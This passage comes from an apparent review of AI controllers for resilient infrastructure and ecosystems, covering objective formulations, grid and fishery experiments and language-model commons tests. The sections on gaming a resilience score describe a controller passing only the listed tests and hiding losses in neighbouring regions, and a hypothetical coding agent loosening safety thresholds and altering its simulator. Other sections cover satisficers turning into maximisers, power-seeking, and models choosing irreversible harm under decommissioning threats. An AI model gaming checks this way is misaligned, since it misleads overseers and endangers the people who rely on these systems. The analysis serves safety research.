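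Some designs search for the worst case instead of listing it. *Real-Time Defense Against Coordinated Cyber-Physical Attacks* (Mazaheri Khamaneh, Wu and colleagues, 2025) combines such a search with limits and penalties. The software first finds the cheapest way to run the generators within voltage and line limits. It then looks for the most damaging attack on those generators, with total attack intensity capped at $K$. With $K = 2$, an attacker could shut down two generators or halve the output of four. Finally, the software finds the cheapest battery response.

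The worst attacks can make it impossible to meet all the limits, which would leave the agent with nothing to learn from. Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues therefore relax some limits after an attack and put weighted penalties on the largest overload and the largest voltage violation. They also fix the generators' schedule before searching for the attack, so the batteries can limit the damage, but the software cannot choose a more expensive, less vulnerable schedule.

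### Keeping a safe future within reach

A viability kernel is the set of states from which the system can still remain acceptable for good. If $K$ is now the set of acceptable states, then

$$\text{Viab}(K) = \{\, s \in K : \text{some policy keeps the system in } K \text{ forever} \,\}$$

The fishery example shows how the two sets differ. Suppose the fleet has to land 90 a year to stay in business. Every stock large enough to supply that catch this year is acceptable, but only stocks of at least 342 are in the kernel. From a stock of 340, the fleet could land 90 a year for more than 30 years before the fishery collapsed. A controller that treats the edge of the kernel as its limit would react decades before one that waits for the catch to fall.

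The designer supplies the acceptable states, a model of how the system changes, and the shocks it must survive. If a bad year can remove an extra five from the stock, and every year might be bad, the kernel's edge moves from 342 to 388. If a bad year can remove an extra 11, the kernel is empty, because the stock never grows by more than 100 a year. An empty kernel may mean that the system will fail whatever the controller does, or only that the designer has assumed an unrealistic run of bad luck.

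In the two-plan example, viability makes the choice depend on how much the operator has in its repair fund. Suppose the operator pays for disasters from this fund and goes out of business if the fund runs out, and that disasters come far enough apart for the fund to recover. With 6,000 in the fund, only plan B is viable. With 15,000, both plans are viable and the kernel gives no reason to prefer either, so a controller that also minimises average cost would run A. A disaster under A would leave only 5,000, and the controller would then have to run B until the fund recovered.

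Computing the kernel of a real grid exactly is infeasible, because even 20 variables with ten levels each give $10^{20}$ states. Engineers therefore approximate the kernel, sometimes with a "shield" that blocks any action leading out of a region they have checked.

### Optimising resilience directly

Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen reverse the usual arrangement by making resilience the objective and cost the constraint. Their general problem is

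$$\min_z F(z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad G(z) \le 0, \quad H(z) = 0$$

where $z$ is an intervention, $F$ is a resilience measure written so that lower is better, $G$ covers limits such as the budget, and $H$ makes the result obey the system's dynamics. If $F$ is the size of a disaster in the two-plan example, a budget of 115 a day allows only A, and a budget of 120 selects B.

The test used a spatial version of the tipping model from the section on measurement. Each place in a line can tip, and a tipped patch can spread to its neighbours. The local pressure is the sum of a common pressure $\mu$, a fixed pattern that is highest in the middle, and the intervention. A place on its own still tips at a local pressure of about 0.385, but once a neighbour has tipped, it can tip at any pressure above zero.

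Without intervention, tipping began at $\mu = -0.09$. The optimiser spent its whole budget on the middle 61% of the line, reducing the pressure there to just under the threshold. This delayed tipping until $\mu = 0.63$. The outer places did not tip even without help, because no damage spread to them from the middle.

But the optimised system has little protection beyond that point. At $\mu = 0.63$ most of the line is just below its threshold and the pressure is above zero everywhere, so a slightly higher pressure should tip the whole line. The optimiser maximised the distance to the first threshold, and its objective did not include what happens after that threshold is crossed.

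When Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen planned for a pressure of 0.7 instead, the budget could not prevent tipping. The optimiser left the centre unprotected and used the budget to stop the damage spreading. Only the centre tipped, at about $-0.12$, whereas without intervention the whole line did. A manager who prepared for 0.7 and faced only 0.5 would have lost the centre unnecessarily. Choosing the best intervention therefore requires forecasting the pressure as well as knowing where the thresholds are. Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen leave to future work how well an optimised system withstands further disturbances.

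### Meeting a target and then stopping

Every formula so far tells the controller to push something as far as it will go. The economist Herbert Simon used the word "satisficing" for behaviour that aims at an acceptable level instead. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) studies a simple learning rule of this kind, which values action $i$ at

$$\frac{n_i}{N}\,(\bar r_i - S)$$

where $n_i/N$ is the share of past trials that used the action, $\bar r_i$ is its average reward and $S$ is the target. An action that beats the target gains value with use, so the controller sticks with it. One that falls short loses value with use, so the controller tries something else.

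If the target is too demanding, the controller never settles on a plan. Suppose it must keep the average daily cost to 105 or less, which neither plan can do in the long run. A would look satisfactory, at 100 a day, until its first disaster. After that, under this rule, the controller would keep alternating between the plans, with about 71% of days on A and 29% on B.

Falling behind a target can also encourage risk-taking. The same paper cites foraging research in which animals that expect too little food tend to prefer variable sources, while those that expect enough prefer reliable ones. An AI controller that is behind on a yearly savings target might similarly have reason to run a grid with less margin.

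If the target is 120, both plans qualify, and the designer must decide how the controller should choose between them. Jobst Heitzig's SatisfIA project, at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, works on this question. Its *aspiration based designs 1 informal introduction* argues that there may be no function that a very capable AI system could safely maximise. The project therefore gives agents constraints to satisfy, which it calls "aspirations". In 2024 the project described its work as exploratory and without clear conclusions.

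Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, turned the idea into an algorithm. The designer chooses several quantities to track and a set $\mathcal{E}_0$ of acceptable expected totals. The agent must find a policy for which

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{totals}] \in \mathcal{E}_0$$

At each step, the agent freely picks one action and, if necessary, adds others to bring the expected totals back into the acceptable set. It gives the free choice the highest probability that the set allows, acts, and then updates the target for the remaining steps. For example, if the acceptable average cost is between 112 and 115 a day and the agent freely chooses B, at 117, it can run B with a probability of about 71% and must run A the rest of the time.

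As with the constrained decision process, an average can hide occasional exposure to disaster. Dima and colleagues' method can address this by tracking whether a bad event happens and capping its probability. A cap of 0.01% on losing more than 5,000 in a day would allow plan A on at most one day in ten. The average cost would then be at least 116.3, so the designer would have to raise the limit of 115.

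Dima and colleagues use the remaining freedom to make the agent more cautious. The agent can favour actions that keep variance low or resemble a default policy, such as one learned from human operators. It can also avoid states with a high "disordering potential", where an internal fault could make the future very unpredictable. In a deterministic system, the disordering potential is the logarithm of the number of action sequences still open. In a power grid, avoiding such states could reduce resilience, because spare lines and alternative routes also leave more sequences open.

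The algorithm guarantees the target only if the target is feasible and the agent knows the true probabilities. In the two-plan example, a wrong disaster rate would invalidate the guarantee just as it misleads a controller that minimises the average.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want satisficing to replace optimisation across the whole economy. They define it as meeting several thresholds at once, none of which can substitute for another. Their model is Kate Raworth's "Doughnut", the space between a social foundation, below which people lack essentials, and an ecological ceiling. They would also cap the energy or computing power that AI uses. For a controller, thresholds that cannot substitute for one another amount to the condition

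$$\min_i\,(u_i - n_i) \ge 0$$

where $u_i$ is the level achieved on measure $i$ and $n_i$ is the level required. A weighted sum would let a large saving in fuel make up for dangerous voltage, and this condition would not. O'Neill and colleagues think an AI system told to get humanity into the Doughnut would be less likely to cause disaster than one told to maximise GDP. This is plausible, but they do not offer an algorithm, and a modest target does not by itself limit how an agent reaches it.

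### Dangerous routes to a modest target

Armstrong (2011) argued in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* that an agent able to change its own code can easily meet any target by turning itself into a maximiser. A maximiser always makes the choice with the highest expected score, so it does at least as well as a satisficer.

A reader's comment on the post gives the example of Sally, a satisficer who needs an expected nine paperclips. She enters a coin-toss game. If she loses, she gets eight. If she wins, she is offered nine, and then ten if she refuses the nine. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so before the toss she expects only 8.5. If she became a maximiser, she would hold out for ten and expect exactly nine. Another comment notes that a satisficer could also build a separate maximiser, which might keep running after the target had been met.

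One reply is to set both a lower and an upper limit on the target. If the grid controller must keep its average cost between 112 and 118, handing the job to a cost-minimiser would bring the cost down to 110 and miss the target. Armstrong argued against a similar proposal that such an agent still maximises a bounded score, so it may go to great lengths to be more certain of success, for instance by endlessly counting the paperclips it has already made. Dima and colleagues' agents have less reason to do this, because only the expected total has to be in range.

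Dima and colleagues also suggest that choosing at random among adequate actions is a safety measure in itself, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. Random choice helps only if most ways of meeting the target are harmless. SatisfIA acknowledges that an agent might get others to maximise for it, but says a rule against this is beyond the project's current scope.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) gives a reason to expect a controller to seek power even if it is not a maximiser. In a simplified game of Pac-Man, the player can die at once or survive to reach either a cherry or an apple. For every assignment of values that makes death the best ending, swapping death's value with that of the cherry or the apple gives two assignments that make survival best. Most goals therefore favour staying alive and keeping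 options open. The argument applies to many kinds of decision-making, including satisficing, but it concerns tendencies across possible goals and cannot be used to predict what a particular controller will do.

How much of this applies to infrastructure depends on what the controller can do. Software that can only adjust generator output cannot rewrite itself or build another agent, so a satisficing objective may suit it well. An agent that writes and maintains the grid's software has far more ways to reach its target.

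### How a controller can game a resilience score

Any resilience score covers only some disturbances and some kinds of loss, and a controller that optimises it gains nothing by protecting against the rest. Suppose a test suite disconnects 20 of a grid's 200 lines, one at a time. A controller could learn to keep spare capacity for those 20 failures and load the grid heavily everywhere else. It would pass every test even if losing any one of the other 180 lines would cause cascading failures.

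A controller can also move risk to where nobody measures it. Suppose it runs plan A so that 8,000 of each disaster's 10,000 loss falls on a neighbouring region. The operator's records then show losses of 100 a day and disasters of 2,000, which beats plan B on the average (102 against 117), on the worst 1% of days (300 against 315) and on the largest daily loss (2,100 against 2,115). The total harm has not changed, but the problem would not show up in any of the formulas because the neighbour's losses are not in the data. Postponing maintenance until after the scoring period similarly moves risk to a time when it isn't measured.

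An agent with enough access could change the test. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes a hypothetical coding agent that maintains a power grid's software and is rewarded for limiting outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the thresholds that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes. Both scores improve while the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises.

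A designer can penalise each such trick once somebody has noticed it, but Marklund and colleagues argue that there are too many to exclude in advance. Under their assumptions, a reward that keeps a fully capable agent safe must satisfy

$$I(r^*;\hat r) \ge \frac{D}{p_{\text{att}}}$$

The left side is how many bits of information the reward $\hat r$ contains about what the designer really wants, $r^*$. $D$ grows with the information needed to identify one safe outcome, and $p_{\text{att}}$ is the highest probability, on average across environments, with which an agent could bring about any particular outcome. If $p_{\text{att}}$ is one in a million, the designer has to supply a million times $D$, because most of the safe outcomes described would be unattainable.

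The theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about others, or only about those in the same group. Engineers can generalise much further, since a voltage that is dangerous today will be dangerous tomorrow. Marklund and colleagues also assume that random behaviour is safe. This is reasonable for a coding agent, because nobody would accept its random changes, but not for a controller that directly controls generators. Their result is therefore a stronger warning about general-purpose agents than about narrow controllers.

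### Making gaming harder

An operator can make the test harder to game by keeping the simulator and the protective thresholds where the controller cannot change them, and by using shocks that the developers have not seen. Counting losses in neighbouring regions and after the scoring period would expose the disguised version of plan A. Several separate thresholds are also harder to game than one combined score, because a gain on one cannot hide a loss on another.

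Others limit how hard the controller optimises. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) takes its name from Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper argues that nobody can tell in advance at what point further optimisation of an imperfect objective becomes harmful, so general-purpose AI needs a limit set beforehand. Marklund and colleagues describe two common ways to impose one, which are to stop training early and to keep the policy close to a trusted base policy. For the second, the controller chooses a probability distribution $P$ over policies to maximise

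$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_P[\hat r] - D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far $P$ departs from the base distribution $P_0$, and $\lambda$ sets how hard the controller optimises.

Suppose human operators run plan B 90% of the time, and the disguised version of A appears to save 15 a day. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the controller runs A 11% of the time, barely more than the operators do. With $\lambda = 0.1$ it runs A 33% of the time, and with $\lambda = 0.5$, 99.5%. A small $\lambda$ would limit the use of A just as much if the saving of 15 were real. Marklund and colleagues prove that some reward and some positive $\lambda$ do better than the starting point, but they don't show how to find them.

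*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent designed to be wary of new schemes. Real rewards run from 0 to 1, but the agent believes that it could also lose $L$. Suppose it now earns 0.9 and finds a new scheme that it believes has a 99% chance of earning 1 and a 1% chance of losing $L$. It refuses the scheme if $L$ is above 9. A trusted mentor takes over whenever the agent's predicted value falls below a set threshold.

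Ebtekar and Cohen prove that such an agent eventually performs nearly as well as its best mentor on average. They also prove that its own optimising will not cause any sufficiently simple kind of bad event unless a mentor has already caused one. Both results apply to an idealised learner, and the safety of the handover depends on the mentor. A human operator could take over a slow decision about reserves, but would have struggled to intervene in the 21 seconds that began the Iberian cascade. An automatic fallback would be fast enough, but its designers would have to anticipate the emergency.

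### The formulations compared

The table compares the formulas, with average cost as a baseline. The last column gives the choice between the original plans A and B.

| Formulation | What the designer supplies | How it tends to fail | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average cost | Probabilities and costs of disasters | A modest error in a rare probability reverses the choice | A |
| Weighted sum | A resilience score and its weight | The weight goes out of date, and no weight selects some compromises | B if disaster losses count more than 1.875 times |
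| Hard constraint | A quantity to limit and the limit | Gives no credit for extra margin, and may be impossible to meet in an emergency | B with a cap of 5,000 on any day's loss |
| Conditional value at risk | The share of worst outcomes, and a simulator that produces them | Neglects ordinary costs, and training can ignore successful runs | B for the worst 1% of days |
| Worst case over models | A set of models | The most extreme model decides | B if the set includes disaster rates above one day in 533 |
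| Viability kernel | Acceptable states, a model of the system and the shocks to survive | Can be empty, or too large to compute | B with 6,000 in the repair fund, either with 15,000 |
| Direct optimisation | A resilience measure and a budget | Neglects whatever the measure leaves out | B if the budget is at least 117 a day |
| Satisficing | One or more targets | Leaves the choice among adequate plans open, and may allow a harmful route | Either with a target of 120, B if a second target caps any day's loss at 5,000 |

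## How trained AI controllers perform when systems are disturbed

Even with a good formula, training may fail to produce the behaviour that the formula rewards, so researchers disturb simulated systems and record how trained controllers perform. Some controllers perform well on power grids over short simulated runs. However, fisheries and forests lost their resilience over years or decades, and few experiments with AI controllers run that long.

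### A safety layer under a grid agent

Many grid experiments use environments from Learning to Run a Power Network, a series of competitions in which AI agents operate simulated grids. The agent works in Grid2Op, the simulator that Tjhay and colleagues also used. At each step, it receives the loading of every line, the output of every generator and customer demand. It can then switch lines on or off, change connections or adjust generators. The run ends early if the grid collapses.

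Papadopoulos and colleagues report that agents in the 2020 competition had to relieve overloads caused by an adversary or by random changes in supply and demand. The 2023 competition also let agents use storage and cut renewable output. The agents mainly tried to prevent overloads, and nobody assessed the grid's stability, so an agent could do well while leaving the grid prone to oscillations that grow.

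Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, trained agents on a 14-node grid, rewarding them for keeping the grid running and penalising overloads and collapse. One agent used a single policy to choose actions directly. Another was hierarchical, with an upper level that set goals for how to connect the grid and a lower level that carried them out. A safety shield simulated the next step and blocked any action that would load a line above 98% of its limit. When an action was blocked, the controller did nothing.

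The stress test forced a line out of service. Runs lasted at most 200 steps, and the table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single policy | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single policy with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Hierarchical agent with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

Malik describes safety under the shield as an invariant that holds no matter how bad the policy is. The middle row contradicts this, since the average peak was well above the 98% the shield was supposed to enforce. After an outage, doing nothing can also overload a line, and looking one step ahead will not reveal an overload that develops later. The shield blocked only about one of the hierarchical agent's actions in every four runs, so most of the agent's advantage probably came from its policy.

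Malik then moved the hierarchical agent to a much larger grid without retraining it. It survived all 200 steps, with a peak loading of 87%. On the same grid, the single policy without a shield also survived all 200 steps and peaked at 88%, while the hierarchical agent without a shield peaked at 98%. Malik mentions no forced outage in these runs, so they are weak evidence of transfer and show mainly that the larger grid was easy to keep going for 200 steps. The paper gives this grid 118 nodes in one place and 59 transmission lines in another, which would be too few to connect them.

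The shield did not reduce the reward in ordinary operation. When no outage was forced, the single policy earned about 12.9 per step with the shield and 11.1 without it. But Malik does not report operating costs, and the added safety may have had drawbacks that the results don't show. According to the paper's appendix, the agents could only disconnect a line or do nothing. Disconnecting a line can steer power away from an overloaded neighbouring line, but it also leaves one fewer line in service when the next failure happens, and peak loading does not measure that loss.

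### Training for security and stability together

Papadopoulos and colleagues' agents lose reward for overloads that a further line failure would cause and gain reward for damping the grid's oscillations. Each run on the nine-node test grid lasted 20 steps. Demand at three places drifted randomly and sometimes jumped up or down by about half.

The researchers compared these agents with others trained only to prevent overloads, with no reward for damping, and with a passive policy that acted only when a line was overloaded or a single failure would overload one. Over 500 unseen runs, the agents trained for both aims averaged 57.7, those trained only to prevent overloads averaged 52.1, and the passive policy averaged −7.2. Both kinds of trained agent almost eliminated overloads.

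The extra damping helped the grid withstand short circuits. In 20 runs that the researchers examined more closely, the agents trained for both aims left the grid with a damping ratio of at least 9.6%, while the ratio under the passive policy never exceeded 8.4%. The researchers then simulated short circuits at each high-voltage node. In all 20 cases, the better-damped grid could tolerate a longer short circuit before its generators lost synchronism.

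The scores depend on weights that the researchers chose, under which one percentage point of damping held for a whole run is worth 4 points. The 5.6-point gap between the two kinds of trained agent therefore equals about 1.4 percentage points of damping, after subtracting the cost of obtaining it. The researchers also included damping in every policy's score, although one kind of agent had never trained for it. The passive policy did badly mainly because it let the generator that balances the system exceed its limits, which a human operator would have corrected.

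The agents obtained the damping by adjusting generators' voltage. The reward deducted 1 point for a 5% voltage change and another point for moving 50 megawatts of output, but nothing for the fuel burned afterwards. An agent could shift production to an expensive power station, lose points only for the shift, and run the station for the rest of the episode. Operators therefore cannot learn from the experiment how much ordinary efficiency they would give up for the added stability.

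The reward also does not increase when voltage stays further from its limits. An agent trained with it could therefore damp oscillations in ways that raise voltage, as Spain's operators did in 2025, as long as its voltage settings stayed within 5% of normal.

Speed is a clear advantage of trained controllers. The battery controller designed by Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues computes its response to an attack in 0.21 milliseconds, far faster than the Iberian cascade unfolded. That figure excludes the time the batteries then take to act. The simulated attacks also hit only generators with a battery beside them, which makes the defence easier than it would be on most grids.

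### Groups of cooperating agents

A grid or a traffic network may have many controllers that must work together. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran 82,620 experiments on such groups. The experiments covered 18 tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and voltage control. The controllers were trained to maximise their shared reward, without disturbances.

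The researchers then applied 13 kinds of disturbance to the agents' observations, actions or environment. They measured robustness as the reward the agents earned during a disturbance, and resilience as the reward they earned after it stopped, starting from the state it had left them in. This is close to engineering resilience, though it measures reward rather than time.

Under mild disturbances, groups that performed better in ordinary conditions also tended to be more robust and more resilient. This link weakened as the disturbances did more damage. Robustness and resilience also did not always go together. Some agents worked well under constant noise but could not recover from an unusual state, often because they had rarely met such states in training. Others could recover from almost any state once the disturbance had ended, but made repeated errors in fine control when the noise was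 constant.

Agents that withstood one kind of disturbance did not reliably withstand another. Agents that coped with errors in their actions could still fail when their observations were wrong. A group that handled a small disturbance to every member could fail when a large one struck a single member. A grid operator who had tested a group of controllers only with noisy sensors would know little about how they would respond to a faulty switch.

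Several training choices helped with ordinary reward, robustness and resilience at once:

- The researchers saved the version of the agents that scored best on all three measures, instead of the last version that training produced.
- They let the network that estimates future reward learn faster than the network that chooses actions.
- They used leaky ReLU, a function inside the neural network that still passes on a small signal when its input is negative.
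- They turned off two standard techniques, GAE and PopArt, which respectively refine estimates of how good an action was and rescale the learning targets.

Sharing one network among all the agents usually hurt performance, especially when the agents had different jobs. More exploration during training helped two of the three learning algorithms.

With the best settings for each task, ordinary reward rose by 52.6% on average, robustness by 34.8% and resilience by 60.3%. These gains required no trade-off between the measures, which suggests that the default settings had been poor. But the researchers chose the best settings using the same three measures they used to report the gains, so the improvement against new disturbances would probably be smaller.

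### Learned harvest rules for walleye

For fisheries, a fair test compares a learned policy with the simple rules managers already use. The 2023 paper *Pretty darn good control* discusses two of these rules. One leaves a fixed number of fish in the water and takes the rest, which is optimal in a simple model but can mean years without a catch. The other takes a constant share of the stock, which cautious managers set somewhat below the level that gives the maximum sustainable yield.

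*Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design* (Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated walleye, a freshwater fish, in Alberta's lakes. Most years produce a moderate number of young fish, but about one year in 40 produces 10 to 30 times the usual number. Each simulation lasted 1,000 years, and the surveys the rules relied on were usually within about 10% of the true values.

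The researchers compared three simple rules with two neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. One network saw only the estimated size of the stock, and the other also saw the average weight of the fish. Canada's standard precautionary rule stops fishing below 40% of a reference stock and reaches the full harvest rate at 80%. The researchers tried that rule both as it stands and with computer-tuned settings. They trained and tuned rules separately for three objectives, which were total catch, a risk-averse score that favours steady catches, and the catch of large "trophy" fish.

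| Rule | Total catch | Risk-averse score | Trophy catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant share of the stock | 237 | 401 | 96 |
| Standard precautionary rule | 229 | 365 | 91 |
| Tuned precautionary rule | 253 | 402 | 89 |
| Network that sees stock size | 250 | 402 | 93 |
| Network that sees stock size and weight | 249 | 391 | 127 |

For total catch and the risk-averse score, the networks did no better than a tuned simple rule, which is much easier for a manager to explain to a fishing community. The second network had an advantage only in trophy fishing, where it did about 30% better than any other rule. It stopped fishing after an exceptional year, waited roughly a decade for the young fish to grow, and then took up to about three quarters of the harvestable stock in a short burst.

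The standard precautionary rule produced a catch about 10% smaller than its tuned version did. Protection against collapse could justify the smaller catch, but such protection adds almost nothing to a rule's score in this simulation. In the model, each spawning fish leaves the most young when the stock is small, so a depleted stock recovers once fishing eases, and there is no threshold below which it keeps shrinking by itself. The chance of an exceptional year also stays the same for all 1,000 years. A learned rule could therefore score well in this model even if it would reduce ecological resilience in a real lake.

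### Two ways to reward staying within bounds

An early study with a longer time horizon shows how much an agent's performance depends on its reward. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) trained an agent to manage a very simple model of the world that tracked carbon in the atmosphere, economic output and knowledge of renewable energy. The agent could support renewable energy through taxes and subsidies, slow economic growth, do both or do neither. It had to keep carbon below a ceiling and output above a floor.

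The researchers tried two rewards. The first gave the agent 1 point for every step within the bounds, and the second gave more points the further the world was from them. With the second reward and enough training, the agent always reached a region where renewable energy kept growing and management could stop. With the first, it sometimes did the same and sometimes settled near the bounds, in an economy without renewable energy. The world could remain there only under constant management, and no available action could bring it back to the safe region.

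Both outcomes earned the full reward for staying within bounds, but they differ greatly in resilience. A pause in management would be harmless in one and would push the world out of bounds in the other. In this case, a modest target of the kind satisficing advocates recommend left the agent free to choose the fragile outcome.

The researchers also trained agents on a larger model, in runs of up to 500 years. Partway through training, agents often did nothing between years 20 and 60, stayed within the bounds for decades and then exceeded the carbon limit after year 100. They learned to act early only after much more training. With further training their performance fell again, possibly because the stored experience they learned from contained too few of the crucial early years. Noisy observations could also sharply reduce their success. The study used 2019 methods and highly simplified models,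 so its failure rates are weak evidence about current AI, but any learner would face the same long delay between cause and harm.

### Language models that share a fishery

A language model can manage a resource without training on it, by reading a description of the task. The 2024 paper *Cooperate or Collapse* introduced GovSim, a test in which several language-model agents share a fishery, a pasture or a polluted environment. In the fishery, five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish. The remaining fish double by the next month, up to that limit, so together the agents can take 50 tonnes a month indefinitely.

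Small models of the time, such as Llama-3-8B, never sustained a resource beyond the first month. Larger ones such as GPT-4o did better, but no model succeeded in every run. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) attributes most of the failures to their inability to reason about the long-term consequences of taking from a shared resource. These models are now old, so their failures are not evidence about current ones.

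Much simpler software can manage the GovSim lake. In *Kant-Q* (2026), reinforcement learning agents sustained it for all 12 months and caught an average of 113 tonnes each, out of a possible 120. An algorithm that learned one action for all five agents reached the full 120. The lake always regrows in the same way, so the standard game is a weak test of resilience.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents fish from a lake that could deteriorate. Each agent needed 7 units of fish a round for 12 rounds, so the group needed 35 a round. In the easy version, the lake could supply 50 a round. In a harder version, its sustainable supply fell to 32.5, and agents could make up the difference only by saving fish in the early rounds. In the hardest, it fell to 28. The agents could also write rules as computer programs and vote on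 them.

Rehm used eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3, with five runs of each. A run succeeded if the community lasted all 12 rounds and nobody starved, although agents could vote to expel a member. In the easy version, 52.5% of runs succeeded when agents could not make rules and 75% when they could. In the harder version, the success rate was 5% either way. In the hardest, it was 0% without rule-making and 2.5% with it.

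A reserve of 100 units raised the success rate in the hardest version from 2.5% to 27.5%. At its worst, the lake fell short by 7 units a round, so the reserve could have covered about 14 such rounds. But the agents first had to pass a rule to share it out, and they could still overfish the lake. Extended reasoning raised the success rate by the same amount, but all 11 of its successful runs involved removing members, while ten of the 11 successful runs with a reserve kept the whole community.

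### Language models under pressure

*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested whether a language model can keep a quantity within a range. In one task, the quantity fell by an average of one unit per step, and the model chose how much to add. The model earned 1 point for each unit it added, but whenever the quantity was more than 10 units from the target, the model lost 10 points for each unit of distance. Raising the quantity from 10 to 11 units above the target would earn 1 point and lose 110.

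The researchers ran each task ten times for 100 steps with Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models from 2024. In many runs, the models acted sensibly for tens of steps, then began to repeat their earlier actions, add more and more, or pursue one objective and neglect another, even as the penalties grew. Newer models are worth testing for this pattern, but these results are not evidence that they show it.

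Northen and Wang (2026) tested newer models in *Beyond the greenwash*. They gave models decisions in which one option would irreversibly harm people, nature or AI systems for a short-term gain, and another would benefit everyone. They increased the pressure over six levels. In prompts at the higher levels, they told the model that only one metric counted, threatened to decommission it or instructed it to ignore side effects.

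Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 never chose the irreversible harm. Eight open models chose it in about 20% to 79% of cases, averaged across pressure levels, with Qwen3.8-27B at 49%. Northen and Wang warn that Claude models helped write the scenarios, which could favour models from the same family. They also scored each model only once.

The objective an operator states can greatly affect a model's decisions. When Northen and Wang told Qwen3-30B, an open model, to talk warmly about sustainability but let the near-term business figure decide, the share of cases in which it chose irreversible harm rose from 25% to 97%. Under the same instruction, the share rose only from 0.4% to 7% for the most resistant version of the model, which had been further trained on material about human, ecological and AI welfare. Each case was a single decision in which the harm was visible, whereas a controller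 that erodes resilience would do so through many small decisions that each look harmless.

### Whether AI has been shown to erode resilience

Every disturbance in these experiments came from a list or a rule that the designers wrote. This is a serious limitation because Li and colleagues found that success against one kind of disturbance poorly predicted success against another. Even Mazaheri Khamaneh and colleagues' search for the worst attack covers only certain generators.

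Short duration is another limitation. Malik's 200 steps would cover less than 17 hours if each represented five minutes, as in Tjhay and colleagues' tests. In managed ecosystems, resilience often declined because something outside the manager's control adapted slowly, such as the mix of grasses or the number of sawmills. Few of the experiments allow for such slow adaptation.

| Experiment | Longest run | What adapts besides the controller |
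|---|---|---|
| Malik, grid | 200 steps | Nothing |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, grid | 20 steps | Nothing, though demand varies at random |
| Montealegre-Mora and colleagues, fishery | 1,000 years | The age structure of the stock |
| Strnad and colleagues, world model | 500 years | The economy, population and energy supply |
| Rehm, shared fishery | 12 rounds | The agents' own rules and savings |

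This gap matters most for grids. The skilled operators in the OPA blackout model would have looked completely successful in a 200-step test with fixed lines and no growth in demand, because the harm they did depended on demand growing while lines were not upgraded.

None of these experiments shows an AI controller trained for efficiency gradually eroding the resilience of the system it runs. Li and colleagues found that settings tuned for ordinary reward can make agents markedly less robust and resilient, but this is a weakness in the agents rather than a change in the system around them. Strnad and colleagues' agent did steer its world into a state from which it could not return to safety, but it was rewarded for staying within bounds rather than for efficiency, and its world had only three variables. The claim that efficiency-trained AI will erode resilience over time is therefore still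 an inference from ecology, blackout models without AI, and how rewards work.

Researchers could test for this erosion by putting two trained agents in a model like OPA, one that minimises cost and one that also preserves margin, and letting demand grow and engineers upgrade lines for several simulated decades. Every few simulated years, they would copy each grid, switch off the agent in the copy and measure the largest outage the copy survives. If the cost-minimising agent's grid survived only smaller outages over time, while its daily record stayed as good as the other's, that would be direct evidence of the erosion, which is so far only an inference.

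## Spare capacity, diversity and human operators as design rules

When a trained controller fails, it does less damage if the surrounding system can keep running without it. That ability depends on decisions that no controller's reward covers, such as how many spare lines a grid has, who supplies its software and whether staff still know how to run the grid by hand.

Resilience researchers have tried to draw rules for such decisions from ecosystems. *Toward Principles for Enhancing the Resilience of Ecosystem Services* (Biggs, Schlüter and colleagues, 2012) identifies seven principles through a literature review, a mock court in which researchers debated the candidates, and a survey of experts. The principles most relevant to infrastructure are to keep redundancy and diversity, manage how tightly parts are connected, watch slow changes, and learn by experiment.

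Levin (2018), in *Resilience and Robustness in Ecological Systems*, gives similar advice but points out that neither a designer nor natural selection shaped ecosystems as wholes. The ecosystems we see are mostly ones that have lasted, and a feature they share need not be why they lasted. Engineers therefore need their own evidence for each rule.

### Redundancy, and an outage it helped to cause

Redundancy in an ecosystem means that several species can do the same job. In Ugandan forests, mammals from mice to chimpanzees spread seeds. Local disturbances harm the smaller species, but the larger ones range further and keep spreading seeds. Engineers provide redundancy with standby computers and the spare power lines that the N-1 rule requires. Biggs and colleagues warn that redundancy also reduces efficiency and adds complexity, because the number of possible interactions grows faster than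 the number of components. Going from 10 components to 20 raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 190.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), the cloud-computing company, suffered an outage on 19 and 20 October 2025 that began with such an interaction. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, it started in DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services rely. Programs find the database through DNS, the internet's address book. One piece of software draws up plans for where to send traffic, and three independent copies of another put the plans into effect. The three copies were there for resilience, but two of them clashed:

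1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, then ran unusually slowly.
2. A faster copy put a much newer plan into effect and began deleting old ones.
3. The slow copy, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one.
4. The faster copy deleted that old plan, which was now the live one.

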